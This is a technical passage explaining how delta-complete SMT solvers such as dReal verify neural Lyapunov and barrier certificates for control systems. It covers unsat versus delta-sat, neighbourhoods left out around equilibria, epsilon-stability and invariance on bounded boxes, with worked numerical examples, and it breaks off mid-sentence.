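If b tanh(b) < 2a², the bound is negative, so the box contains no counterexample and the solver can discard it. On [0.5, 1] the bound is −0.25 + 0.381 = 0.131, although the true maximum is −0.134. The bound is loose because it uses x = 0.5 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, but x cannot have both values at once. Splitting the box reduces this error, giving bounds of −0.012 on [0.5, 0.75] and −0.182 on [0.75, 1]. Both are negative, so the solver discards both halves and returns unsat.

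Pruning can make even this split unnecessary. A counterexample must satisfy x² ≤ 0.5x tanh(x). On [0.5, 1], the right side is at most 0.381, so x is at most 0.617. On the remaining box, [0.5, 0.617], the right side is at most 0.169, so x is at most 0.412. This is below the box's lower bound of 0.5, so [0.5, 1] contains no counterexample.

The boxes have to be smaller closer to the origin. Since tanh(b) < b, a box [a, b] closes whenever b is at most √2 times a. Halving the distance to the origin therefore requires about two more boxes. A box that touches the origin never closes, which is one reason these checks leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. On [0.1, 1], repeated halving without any pruning closes the region with nine boxes.

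### What unsat proves

In the pseudocode, δ is used only to decide whether to split a box or stop. The solver discards a box only if the original constraint has no solution there, so when no boxes are left, the original formula has no solution anywhere in the region, whatever the value of δ.

In the run on [0.1, 1], the largest value of V̇ is −0.005, at x = 0.1. After four halvings towards the origin, the solver reaches the box [0.1, 0.156], where the computed interval for V̇ runs from −0.019 to 0.002. The interval includes positive numbers, so the solver can't yet rule out the box. With δ = 0.01, the interval is wider than δ, so the solver splits the box and rules out both halves, and the final answer is unsat. This proves V̇(x) < 0 at every state in [0.1, 1], even though the weakened formula, V̇(x) ≥ −0.01, has a solution at x = 0.1. A run with a smaller δ would prove the same thing. With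 δ = 0.03, the interval is narrower than δ, so the solver stops at this box and returns delta-sat, which proves nothing about the candidate.

If dReal returns unsat, there are therefore no counterexamples in the region it searched, and the certificate holds there exactly, not just "up to delta". Some descriptions in the literature obscure this. Bae, Kong and Gao, in *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal*, describe the tool as checking satisfiability "up to a given precision", which is accurate for delta-sat but not for unsat. The training loop in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) ends when there are no counterexamples "within δ", but that qualifier is unnecessary if the solver has returned unsat. The guarantee still requires that the query express the right property and that the solver be free of bugs. Gao, Kong and Clarke address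 the risk of bugs in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) by having the solver produce a proof that a separate program can check.

"Up to delta" correctly describes a guarantee when delta-sat is the answer that counts as success. Kong and colleagues use their solver to search for the Lyapunov function itself, asking whether some choice of coefficients makes the conditions hold for all states. A positive answer is delta-sat, and the coefficients it returns are guaranteed to satisfy only the weakened conditions, under which V̇ could be as high as δ at some states. To turn the result into a proof, one can fix those coefficients and run a second query for a counterexample. If that query returns unsat, the function satisfies the exact conditions.

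### What delta-sat leaves open

In a search for counterexamples, delta-sat can have three causes. The candidate may violate a condition, as V = x² does when the coefficient of tanh in the running example is 0.75. It may satisfy the conditions, but by a margin too small for even tight bounds to distinguish from a violation at the chosen δ. Or the margin may be large enough, but the interval bounds are loose and the solver stops before splitting has tightened them. This happened in the run with δ = 0.03, where one more split would have ruled out the box.

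*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes the solver as finding a violation when a box becomes smaller than δ without passing the check. This is too strong, because such a box may not contain a violation. The mistake is harmless in that paper, since the method only draws new training samples from around the box, but it would be wrong to reject the candidate outright on the same evidence.

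Cao and colleagues treat delta-sat as inconclusive, and their results include cases where it was a false alarm. Their system produced 81 certificates with 296 conditions to prove. SMT solvers proved 253 of these by returning unsat. Eight others ended in delta-sat, but Lean later accepted proofs of all eight. These figures don't show how often delta-sat is a false alarm in general, because the 81 certificates are the ones that eventually passed, so all their conditions are true. Cao and colleagues also rechecked 19 certificates from earlier tools against the exact conditions, without an excluded neighbourhood or any other relaxation. Four ended in delta-sat and so remain undecided.

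One remedy is to run the solver again with a smaller δ, as Gao and colleagues suggest for theorem proving. If V̇ is negative everywhere on a closed, bounded region, its maximum m there is also negative, and the solver must return unsat for any δ smaller than |m|. On [0.1, 1] in the running example, any δ below 0.0049 is small enough. With a smaller δ, however, the solver may have to split boxes further before it can stop.

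A smaller δ can never confirm that a violation is real. To confirm one, Kong and colleagues make the query stricter. The solver searches for a state where V̇(x) ≥ η instead of V̇(x) ≥ 0, with η a positive number larger than δ. If it returns delta-sat, some state has V̇(x) ≥ η − δ, which is positive, so a real counterexample exists. In the variant with coefficient 0.75, V̇ is about 0.097 at x = 0.5. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the solver must therefore return delta-sat, which proves that V̇ is at least 0.009 somewhere. But unsat would now prove only that V̇ stays below 0.01, not that it is negative. Alternating between the two kinds of query, with η and δ shrinking each time, eventually settles every case except m = 0.

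### Rescaling the candidate

If V is a Lyapunov function, so is cV for any positive number c. The two functions have the same sublevel sets, at levels that differ by a factor of c, and can be used to prove the same facts about the system. But the Lie derivative of cV is c times as large, so checking cV with tolerance δ is like checking V with tolerance δ/c.

With V = 0.01x² in place of x², dReal's default tolerance of 0.001 is equivalent to a tolerance of 0.1 for x². On [0.1, 1], repeated halving now stops at the box [0.1, 0.2125], where the interval for V̇ is only about 0.0005 wide and still includes positive numbers, so the answer is delta-sat. With V = x² and the same default tolerance, the answer is unsat. With V = 0.0001x², the interval for V̇ on the whole starting box is already narrower than δ, so the solver returns delta-sat without splitting it.

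A value of δ is thus meaningless without the scale of V, and a small δ does not indicate a more careful proof. This dependence on scale also makes delta-sat harder to interpret. Gao (2014), in *Descriptive Control Theory*, argues that the version of a problem with small numerical errors is the one that matters in practice. Gao and colleagues had already made the same point about safety: if a system would become unsafe under a tiny perturbation, engineers should hardly call it safe. This is convincing when the formula describes the system's motion, because the tolerance then corresponds to a small physical disturbance. In a Lyapunov query, however, the tolerance applies to an inequality about V, which the designer chose. Multiplying V by 0.01 or by 100 does not change how fast the running example converges, so a delta-sat answer for 0.01x² is no evidence that the system is fragile.

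### Neural Lyapunov Control

In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao made the first prominent use of a delta-complete solver on neural Lyapunov functions in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The controller started from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the system near the equilibrium. The Lyapunov function was a randomly initialized two-layer tanh network with one input per state variable and one output. They ruled out ReLU because the Lie derivative has to exist at every state.

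The training loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk, averages three penalties over sampled states: the amount by which V is below zero, the amount by which V̇ is above zero, and the square of V(0). After training, dReal searched for a state with

x₁² + … + x_n² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0),

where ε sets the size of the neighbourhood that the check leaves out. When dReal returned delta-sat, they retrained with states from the result. Some of these may have been false alarms, but training computes the loss afresh at each state, so an extra valid state does no damage. They used δ = 0.01 throughout and note, correctly, that this choice doesn't affect the guarantee.

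The method was tested on four systems: an inverted pendulum, a wheeled vehicle following a circular path, a ducted fan (a model of a hovering aircraft) and a jointed robot keeping its balance. The times are apparently in seconds.

| System | State variables | Training iterations | Learning time | dReal time | Final ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 430 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Path following | 2 | 610 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
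| Ducted fan | 6 | 3,000 | 1,455.16 | 50.84 | 0.01 |
| Two-link balancing | 4 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 458.27 | 0.01 |

Chang and colleagues originally described the last system as a humanoid robot with three links, but a revised version describes two links and gives the same times. Learning took far longer than checking on all four systems. But compared with the pendulum, the robot took over 700 times as long to check, and the share of time spent in dReal was about three times as large.

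dReal confirmed the conditions up to a distance of 6 from the origin for the pendulum, 0.8 for path following and 0.5 for the two-link robot. During training, ε was 0.25, so the formula above excludes a ball of radius 0.5. That ball fills the robot's whole domain, so only the later check with ε = 0.01 supports the result for this system. Chang and colleagues report that their regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of the LQR controllers.

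Unsat proves the exact conditions only if the query contains them. For the ducted fan and the balancing robot, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Unlike δ, this relaxation weakens what unsat proves. For example, if a user replaces V̇(x) ≥ 0 in the query with V̇(x) ≥ 0.001, unsat proves only that V̇ is below 0.001, so V could still be rising slowly at some states. The unsat answers for these two systems therefore prove the relaxed conditions, while those for the pendulum and the vehicle prove the original ones outside the excluded ball.

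## Why does the check break down at the equilibrium, and what is proved when a neighbourhood is left out?

Solvers with a tolerance fail close to the equilibrium, where V and V̇ shrink to zero, so most checks leave out a small neighbourhood of it. These checks can prove that trajectories reach the neighbourhood, but not that they converge to the equilibrium. For many systems, a short separate argument about the linear part of the dynamics proves convergence.

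### Why a box at the origin never closes

In the running example, the Lie derivative is V̇ = −x² + 0.5x tanh(x). On the box [0, b], the first term lies in [−b², 0] and the second in [0, 0.5b tanh(b)], so the interval for their sum always includes zero. Tighter bounds don't help, because the true maximum of V̇ on the box is zero, at x = 0, and neither does splitting, because one of the smaller boxes always contains the origin.

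The query requires x ≠ 0, but delta-weakening removes this restriction. It turns |x| > 0 into |x| ≥ −δ, which is true at x = 0, so the origin solves the weakened query for every δ. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) point this out for a closely related inequality in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*. States near the origin also solve the weakened query. With δ = 0.001, every state with |x| up to about 0.045 satisfies V̇(x) ≥ −0.001, and every state with |x| up to about 0.032 satisfies V(x) ≤ 0.001, the weakened violation of positivity. Since V̇ is close to −0.5x² near the origin, making δ 100 times smaller shrinks the affected interval only tenfold.

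*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* excludes a ball around the equilibrium to avoid arithmetic underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero. Underflow is a minor part of the problem, because x² doesn't underflow in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic until |x| is around 10⁻¹⁵⁴, and a box at the origin stays undecided even if the interval arithmetic is exact. The problem also affects tools other than SMT solvers. According to *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026), verifiers built for neural networks also report potential counterexamples arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

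### What can happen inside the excluded ball

If the query covers only 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, the solver can answer it. In the running example, V̇ is at most −0.005 on this region, so V falls from at most 1 to 0.01 within 200 time units, and the trajectory enters the interval [−0.1, 0.1]. It cannot leave again, because V is falling at both ends, but the check does not establish how it moves inside the interval.

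Leaving out a neighbourhood can hide an unstable origin, as happens when the coefficient of tanh is changed from 0.25 to 0.501. With V = x², the Lie derivative is then negative at every state with 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, although only about −0.000013 at |x| = 0.1, so a solver with a small enough δ must return unsat. But every trajectory that starts in [−1, 1], except at the origin, settles at about 0.077 or −0.077.

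The origin is stable if, for every distance ε, trajectories that start close enough to the origin never get farther away than ε. It is attractive if all trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Neither property implies the other, and an equilibrium with both is called asymptotically stable. The Lyapunov conditions prove asymptotic stability if they hold on a full neighbourhood of the origin, but they prove neither property if a ball around the origin is left out. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) excludes such a ball, so it claims at most "practical stability", which means that trajectories end up near the equilibrium and remain there.

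Leaving out a larger ball weakens the guarantee more. *Neural Lyapunov Control* leaves a ball of radius 0.2 out of its final check for the inverted pendulum. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out the pendulum coming to rest at a tilt of up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

In several dimensions, a trajectory can also leave the ball after entering it. Suppose V = x² + 100y² and the check excludes a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin. V equals 1 at both (0, 0.1), on the ball's surface, and (1, 0). A trajectory could leave the ball at the first point and travel almost to the second with V decreasing throughout. Excluding a ball of radius 0.1 therefore guarantees only that the trajectory stays within a distance of 1 from the origin.

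### Epsilon-stability

In 2019, Gao and colleagues formally defined the weaker guarantee in a way that accounts for such excursions. An equilibrium is ε-stable if, for every distance τ ≥ ε, trajectories that start close enough to it stay within τ of it. The usual definition requires this for every τ > 0. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, describe the change as enlarging the target from a point to a ball, while trajectories still start from small disturbances of the point. Inside the ball of radius ε, the system may do anything, including oscillate forever.

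The matching certificate uses two balls. A function V on a region D that contains the ball of radius ε is an ε-Lyapunov function if there are a smaller radius ε′ and positive numbers α, β and γ, with β < α, such that

- V(x) ≥ α at every state in D outside the ball of radius ε;
- V(x) ≤ β at every state in the ball of radius ε′;
- V̇(x) ≤ −γ at every state in D outside the ball of radius ε′.

These conditions imply ε-stability. Suppose a trajectory starts in the smaller ball and reaches the surface of the larger one. Consider the last time before this that it was on the surface of the smaller ball. V was at most β then and is at least α now, so V has risen. But the trajectory has been between the two surfaces since then, where V falls at a rate of at least γ, which is a contradiction. The trajectory may leave the smaller ball, but it always comes back because V cannot fall forever between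 the surfaces.

In the running example, V = x² is an ε-Lyapunov function for ε = 0.1. With ε′ = 0.05, one can take α = 0.01, β = 0.0025 and γ = 0.00125, so a trajectory that starts within 0.05 of the origin stays within 0.1. For V = x² + 100y², the condition β < α requires ε′ to be less than a tenth of ε.

All three conditions have margins, as a delta-complete solver requires. The method is sound, because an unsat answer is exact. It is also "relatively complete", meaning that for every ε-Lyapunov function there is some δ such that any delta-complete solver must confirm the conditions at that δ or any smaller one. The user doesn't have to guess α, β and γ, because they can be read off from the smallest value of V outside the larger ball, the largest value of V inside the smaller ball, and the largest value of V̇. Only ε′ requires a search, and bisection is enough.

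The new conditions do not imply the standard ones. For the system with coefficient 0.501, V = x² is an ε-Lyapunov function with ε = 0.2 and ε′ = 0.1, although the origin is unstable. The converse also fails under a weaker standard definition, which requires only V̇ ≤ 0. The energy of a frictionless pendulum satisfies that definition, but it never decreases, so no γ exists. Under the strict condition V̇ < 0 on a closed, bounded region, a Lyapunov function is always an ε-Lyapunov function for every ε whose ball fits inside the region, because V has a positive minimum outside the larger ball and V̇ has a negative maximum outside the smaller one.

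The excluded ball can be extremely small. The Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time is a two-variable system whose trajectories spiral into the origin from inside a closed loop. For this system, dReal proved that a polynomial of degree six is an ε-Lyapunov function with ε = 10⁻¹². It also confirmed ε-Lyapunov functions for a pendulum, with δ = 10⁻⁵⁰, and for a simplified jet engine, with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 10⁻²⁰. A small ball needs a tiny δ because the margin by which V̇ is negative shrinks with the square of the distance from the equilibrium. In the running example, V̇ is about −5 × 10⁻²¹ at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰.

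Tan and Platzer later proved the jet engine result again in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that derives such properties step by step from a few axioms, though they had to do some of the arithmetic reasoning by hand. The functions in these experiments were polynomials built from simulation data, not neural networks. Their formulas are much shorter than a trained network's, so the results don't show that balls this small are practical for neural candidates.

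### Barrier functions with a margin

Barrier functions are less prone to this problem, because their zero level normally stays away from the equilibrium. A tolerance can still make the check fail on the initial set. If some initial state has B(x) = 0, which the conditions allow, that state satisfies the weakened form of the counterexample condition B(x) > 0, whatever the value of δ.

Type 1, the simpler kind of ε-barrier function, uses the level B = −ε in place of B = 0. It requires B(x) ≤ −ε at every initial state and, for some γ > 0, Ḃ(x) ≤ −γ wherever B(x) = −ε. The function B + ε is then an ordinary strict barrier, so B never rises above −ε along a trajectory starting from an initial state. Such a trajectory cannot reach the unsafe states, where B > 0, and the value of B stays at least ε below zero. The barrier from the running example, B(x) = x² − 2.25, meets these conditions with ε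 = 0.25, because B is at most −1.25 on the initial set and Ḃ is about −1.37 at x = ±√2, where B = −0.25.

A Type 2 barrier lets trajectories leave the set for a while. For some time T, it requires that

- B(x) ≤ −ε at every initial state;
- every trajectory that starts where B ≤ −ε is strictly deeper inside after time T, at B ≤ −ε′ for some fixed ε′ > ε;
- between times 0 and T, B stays at or below some fixed negative number, which may be closer to zero than −ε.

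The trajectory is therefore back inside the set at times T, 2T, 3T and so on, and B stays negative in between. This makes it possible to use a set with a convenient shape, such as a square around the origin, even when it is not forward invariant. If trajectories spiral inwards, for example, a state near a corner of the square swings out past the middle of the next side before it comes back. However, the solver has to enclose the trajectories over the period T, not just evaluate the vector field at single states. In one two-variable example, some trajectories were outside the set at times 0.14 and 0.28, but all were back inside by 0.4, and dReal confirmed that none could reach the unsafe square.

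For the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, dReal proved that the polynomial's level set at 90 is a Type 1 barrier, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁴. The level set at 110 lies outside the closed loop that bounds the region of attraction, so it is not a barrier. The pendulum has barriers at every level from 0.1 to 10 with ε = 0.01, and the jet engine at every level from 1 to 10 with ε = 0.1. The largest system, with four state variables, was an engine controller that keeps the air-to-fuel ratio near its ideal value. dReal confirmed a barrier for it built from 14 terms of degree at most two.

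### Using the linear part near the origin

True asymptotic stability can often be recovered by treating the neighbourhood of the origin separately. Write the system as dx/dt = Ax + g(x), where the matrix A gives the linear part at the origin and the remainder g(x) shrinks faster than x. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the linear system dx/dt = Ax converges to the origin, and solving the matrix equation PA + AᵀP = −I gives a quadratic Lyapunov function for it, V_P(x) = xᵀPx. Along the full system,

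V̇_P(x) = −|x|² + 2xᵀPg(x).

It is enough to show that 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r|x|² for some r below 1. But both sides are zero at the origin, so dReal fails on this inequality for the same reason as before.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem with the mean value theorem. Since g(0) = 0, the vector Pg(x) equals the average of the matrix P·Dg along the segment from the origin to x, multiplied by x, where Dg is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. The length of Pg(x) is therefore at most |x| times the largest norm of P·Dg on the segment. So the solver only has to confirm

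2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

at every state where V_P(x) ≤ c. This set is an ellipsoid and contains the whole segment. In effect, the factor |x|² has been divided out by hand. The left side is zero at the origin while the right side is still r, so the check has its widest margin exactly where the old one had none. If it succeeds, every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid converges to the origin.

In the running example, the linear part is −0.25x and the remainder is g(x) = 0.25 tanh(x) − 0.25x, with derivative −0.25 tanh²(x). The matrix equation becomes −0.5P = −1, so P = 2, and the condition to check is

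tanh²(x) ≤ r, for some r below 1.

On [−1, 1], the left side never exceeds 0.581. With r = 0.9999, the solver can therefore verify the whole interval, including the origin, as a single box. This proves that V̇_P is at most −0.0001x² on the interval, so it is negative there except at the origin.

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, and dReal confirms the condition with r = 0.9999 within a millisecond. The remainder is sin(x₁) − x₁, whose derivative, cos(x₁) − 1, always lies between −2 and 0. This keeps the left side of the condition below 0.976 at every state, so the proof covers the whole plane. For the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, the condition holds with the same r on the ellipse V_P ≤ 0.29, whose boundary lies between 0.40 and 0.65 from the origin.

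A neural function W can then extend the region. The solver also checks that W decreases at a rate above some positive minimum wherever c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂, and that every state with W(x) ≤ c₁ lies in the ellipsoid. If the set where W ≤ c₂ also doesn't touch the boundary of the checked region, trajectories that start in it enter the ellipsoid, where the quadratic function proves that they converge to the origin. W doesn't have to be zero at the origin. On the Van der Pol system, this procedure certified 96% of the true region of attraction by volume, using a network with three hidden layers of ten units. That check took dReal almost seven hours. With two such layers, the check took 31 seconds and certified 87%.

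The linear part of the jet engine model also has eigenvalues with negative real parts, so its origin is asymptotically stable. Leaving out a ball of radius 10⁻¹⁰ therefore left this property unproved, although it can be proved. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* combines the two approaches by removing a ball from the dReal query and covering it with a local Lyapunov argument. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the linear method to systems with random noise. There too, the quantity to be bounded is zero at the origin and the bound is positive, so the check succeeds on a small enough ellipsoid.

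Second derivatives give another way to divide out |x|². If a function and its gradient both vanish at the origin, a bound on its second derivatives gives a quadratic bound on the function. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* uses this to bound the error of a network that approximately solves an equation for V. In the running example, the second derivative of V̇ is at most −1 at every x, so V̇(x) ≤ −0.5x² everywhere, and no neighbourhood has to be left out.

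These repairs work only if the linear part converges by itself. In the variant with coefficient 0.5, the linear part is zero and the matrix equation has no solution. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the linear part with the lowest-degree part of the vector field and bounds what remains. For coefficient 0.5, this part is −x³/6, and dividing V̇ by x⁴ gives a quantity close to −1/3. Outside the inner neighbourhood, dReal or a neural-network verifier completes the check. Exact methods may not need this division. For example, Yarbrough and colleagues prove asymptotic stability for ReLU networks by showing that V decreases in the interior of every activation region, including those that touch the origin.

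### Positivity by design

Some candidates are positive by construction, which removes one of the conditions from the check. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a tanh network with one hidden layer and P is positive definite, so that xᵀPx > 0 for every x ≠ 0. Whatever the weights of φ, V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. The decrease condition is still open, however, and V̇ still vanishes at the origin.

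The choice of P makes the Lie derivative of V negative at every nonzero point near the origin. The network's term is approximately quadratic there, and P is αP₁ minus the matrix of that quadratic, where P₁ solves the Lyapunov equation for the system's linear part. The quadratic terms of V then add up to exactly αxᵀP₁x, and the Lie derivative is −α|x|² plus a higher-order remainder. Bounds on the derivatives of the vector field and on the weights give an explicit radius within which the remainder is smaller than α|x|². A large enough α keeps P positive definite.

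Outside that radius, dReal checks small cubes centred on the training points. In the two experiments, which used 512 hidden units, the query excluded a ball of radius 0.0001. The hand derivation and the dReal check together prove asymptotic stability only if the radius derived by hand is at least 0.0001 for the trained weights.

### Tolerances in the decrease condition

Some verifiers check the whole region instead of leaving out a ball, but allow small violations of the decrease condition. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) reports both practices in earlier work. Unlike dReal's δ, such a tolerance changes the property being proved. In discrete time, the condition V(x_{t+1}) ≤ V(x_t) + e would be nearly worthless, since V could rise by e at every step forever.

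A tolerance is useful if the condition also demands a proportional decrease. Suppose that, throughout a forward invariant set,

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x_t) + e,

with κ between 0 and 1. Subtracting e/κ from both sides gives

V(x_{t+1}) − e/κ ≤ (1 − κ)(V(x_t) − e/κ).

Each step multiplies the excess of V over e/κ by at most 1 − κ, so in the limit V is at most e/κ. With e = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻⁵, ten times the tolerance. For V = x², the state ends up within about 0.0032 of the origin. As with δ, whether e is small enough depends on the scale of V.

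The condition has to hold on an invariant set, because it would not cover a trajectory that left the set. If no step jumps out of the region the solver checked, a sublevel set V ≤ c with c ≥ e/κ is invariant, because (1 − κ)c + e is then at most c.

### Convergence to a small set in discrete time

Wu and colleagues prove a result for discrete-time systems when the check leaves out a ball of radius ε around the origin, with distance measured by the largest absolute coordinate. They require that V(0) = 0 and that, at every state in the region outside the ball, V(x) > 0 and V decreases by more than a fixed amount ζ > 0 per step. The region must be closed and bounded, and trajectories must start in a sublevel set of V from which no single step leaves the region. The vector field, V and the controller must be Lipschitz continuous. At the origin, the controller's output must differ from the input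 that holds the system there by at most a fixed multiple of ε.

Every trajectory then reaches the ball within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, because V would otherwise become negative outside it. Unlike a continuous trajectory, a discrete-time one can leave the ball again without landing on its surface. The Lipschitz bounds limit how far it can move in one step, so V is at most c₂ε after the jump, where c₂ is a constant that depends on the Lipschitz constants. If ε is small enough that the set where V ≤ c₂ε fits inside the original sublevel set, V stays at or below c₂ε from then on, and the trajectory keeps returning to the ball.

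With a time step of one unit, the running example becomes x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.25 tanh(x_t). Take V = x² and exclude a ball of radius ε = 0.1. Outside the ball, V falls by more than 0.004 per step, so a trajectory from x = 1 needs at most 250 steps to enter it, and in fact takes eight. On [−1, 1], V has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the map has a Lipschitz constant of 0.75, so V is at most 2 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.15 after a step out of the ball. The theorem's argument therefore guarantees only that |x| stays below about 0.39 once the trajectory has entered the ball. That bound is almost four times the excluded radius, although no trajectory of this system leaves the ball after entering it.

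The last part of the theorem is that trajectories eventually stay within any chosen distance η of the origin if ε is small enough. A single check, with ε fixed, proves this only for distances η beyond which V is everywhere larger than c₂ε, so it does not prove convergence to the origin. To prove the result for a smaller η, the same V and controller have to pass the check again with a smaller ball.

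## What does a certificate checked on a bounded box guarantee?

A verifier can prove that V decreases at every state in a box, but a trajectory may still leave the box and reach states that the proof does not cover. The check therefore guarantees convergence only from a set that trajectories cannot leave, and this set is usually smaller than the box.

### Why the variables need bounds

A delta-complete solver needs a finite range for each variable because even the relaxed problem is undecidable without one. Mixed-integer programs and bound propagation also need finite ranges, but for other reasons.

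A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Wu and colleagues encode y = max(0, z) with a variable a that is 0 or 1. One of their constraints is y ≤ Ua, where U is an upper bound on z. If the state can be arbitrarily large, z usually has no upper bound, so no number can serve as U.

Bound propagation encloses a function between two linear functions. No straight line stays above ReLU on the whole real line, because its slope would have to be at least 1 to stay above ReLU on the right and at most 0 to stay above it on the left. A linear lower bound may exist, but unless it is flat, it has no finite minimum over the real numbers.

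The best-known verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, accepts only boxes as input regions, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial. Lyapunov and barrier theory, however, uses sublevel sets, which have no simple description when the function is a neural network. The conditions must therefore be rewritten so that a verifier can check them on a box containing the sublevel set.

### Decrease on the box is not enough

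The running example, dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.25 tanh(x), hides the problem, because the interval [−1, 1] is itself a sublevel set of x² and no trajectory leaves it. A linear system with two variables is enough to show it:

dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y, with V = x² + 8y².

The Lie derivative is −2x² + 8xy − 16y², which equals −2(x − 2y)² − 8y², so it is negative on the whole box [−1, 1]² except at the origin. But the trajectory from (0.5, 1) has x = (0.5 + 4t)e^(−t), so it leaves the box at about t = 0.17, when x reaches 1. By then V has fallen from 8.25 to about 6.7, because 8y² has fallen by more than x² has risen.

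After the trajectory leaves the box, its path depends on the dynamics outside. If the same equations hold everywhere, x peaks at about 1.67 and the trajectory re-enters the box at about t = 2.25. If dx/dt instead has an extra term, 10(x − 1), beyond x = 1, then x grows roughly like e^(9t) and the trajectory never returns. The two systems are identical inside the box, so any check confined to the box gives the same result for both.

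Sublevel sets of V solve this problem. The smallest value of V on the boundary of the box is 1, at (±1, 0). For any c below 1, the set V ≤ c is an ellipse inside the box, so it is forward invariant. The ellipse has area πc/√8, so these sets cover up to about 28% of the box. This estimate is conservative, since the exact solution gives about 66% as the share of the box from which trajectories never leave.

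### Continuous time: the field on the faces

The set can be larger if it is allowed to touch the faces of the box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, give a theorem for this case. Let D be the box, let n be the vector that points straight out of a face, and choose two levels 0 < c₁ < c₂. Suppose that

- V̇(x) < 0 at every x in D with c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂;
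- f(x)·n < 0 at every x on a face of D with V(x) ≤ c₂.

Let S₁ be the part of D where V ≤ c₁, and let S₂ be the part where V ≤ c₂. Then every trajectory that starts in S₂ stays in S₂, enters S₁ in finite time and then stays there.

To prove this, suppose a trajectory leaves S₂, and let T be the last moment before it first does so. If the state at time T is on one or more faces of the box, it moves inward from each of them by the second condition. If V equals c₂ at time T, V falls by the first condition. By continuity, the state cannot immediately cross a face it is not on, and V cannot immediately exceed c₂ if it is below c₂ at time T. The trajectory therefore remains in S₂ for some time after T, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that no trajectory leaves S₁. The part of D where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ is closed and bounded, so V falls there at a rate of at least some γ > 0. A trajectory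 can therefore spend at most (c₂ − c₁)/γ time units there before entering S₁.

The first condition must also hold where V equals c₁, although the printed theorem requires it only where V is greater than c₁. For example, suppose dx/dt = 0.5 − x, V = x² and c₁ = 0.25. V decreases wherever it exceeds 0.25, but the trajectory from x = 0.8 approaches 0.5 without reaching it, so V never falls to 0.25. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their later tutorial by requiring V̇ ≤ −κV for some κ > 0, which makes V fall at a rate of at least κc₁ throughout the band.

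In the linear example, dx/dt = −1 + 4y on the face x = 1, so the field points inward when y < 0.25. On that face, V ≤ 1.4 only if |y| is below about 0.224, so the conditions hold with c₂ = 1.4. The limit is c₂ = 1.5, where the set V ≤ c₂ reaches the point (1, 0.25). At that point dx/dt is zero but y is falling, so the trajectory turns back into the box at once. The ellipse V ≤ 1.5, cut off at x = ±1, covers about 38% of the box.

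The guarantee does not cover the parts of the ellipse outside the box. According to the 2025 theorem, the whole sublevel set is forward invariant, but the proof covers only the part inside the box. In the system with the extra term, V is 1.44 at (1.2, 0), below 1.5, but dx/dt is 0.8 there and the trajectory starting at that point moves away forever.

If V > c₂ on every face, the second condition holds. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), a tool for learning and checking neural Lyapunov functions, uses this simpler requirement and has dReal confirm that each sublevel set lies in the interior of the box. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* uses it too and notes that the trajectories then exist for all time because they stay in a closed, bounded set.

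A verifier that accepts only boxes can check both conditions once they are written with "or". Since "if A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", they become

- V̇(x) < 0 or V(x) < c₁ or V(x) > c₂, for every x in D;
- f(x)·n < 0 or V(x) > c₂, for every x on each face.

A face is a box with one variable fixed, so a system with n variables needs 2n face checks. When the verifier splits D into smaller boxes, it only has to prove one of the alternatives on each. In the linear example, V is at least 2.25 on [0.5, 1]², so with c₂ = 1.4 the verifier doesn't need to check V̇ on that box.

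### Discrete time: the next state

A discrete-time trajectory can jump over the boundary without ever landing on a face. Replacing the linear system by steps of 0.25 time units gives

x_{t+1} = 0.75x_t + y_t, y_{t+1} = 0.75y_t.

V = x² + 8y² still decreases at every state except the origin, but one step takes (0.5, 1) to (1.375, 0.75), which is outside the box. So the check has to cover the next state from every point in the set, not just from points on the faces.

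Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build this requirement into the condition. Let V be continuous, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and let κ be between 0 and 1. For a level ρ > 0, every x in D must satisfy

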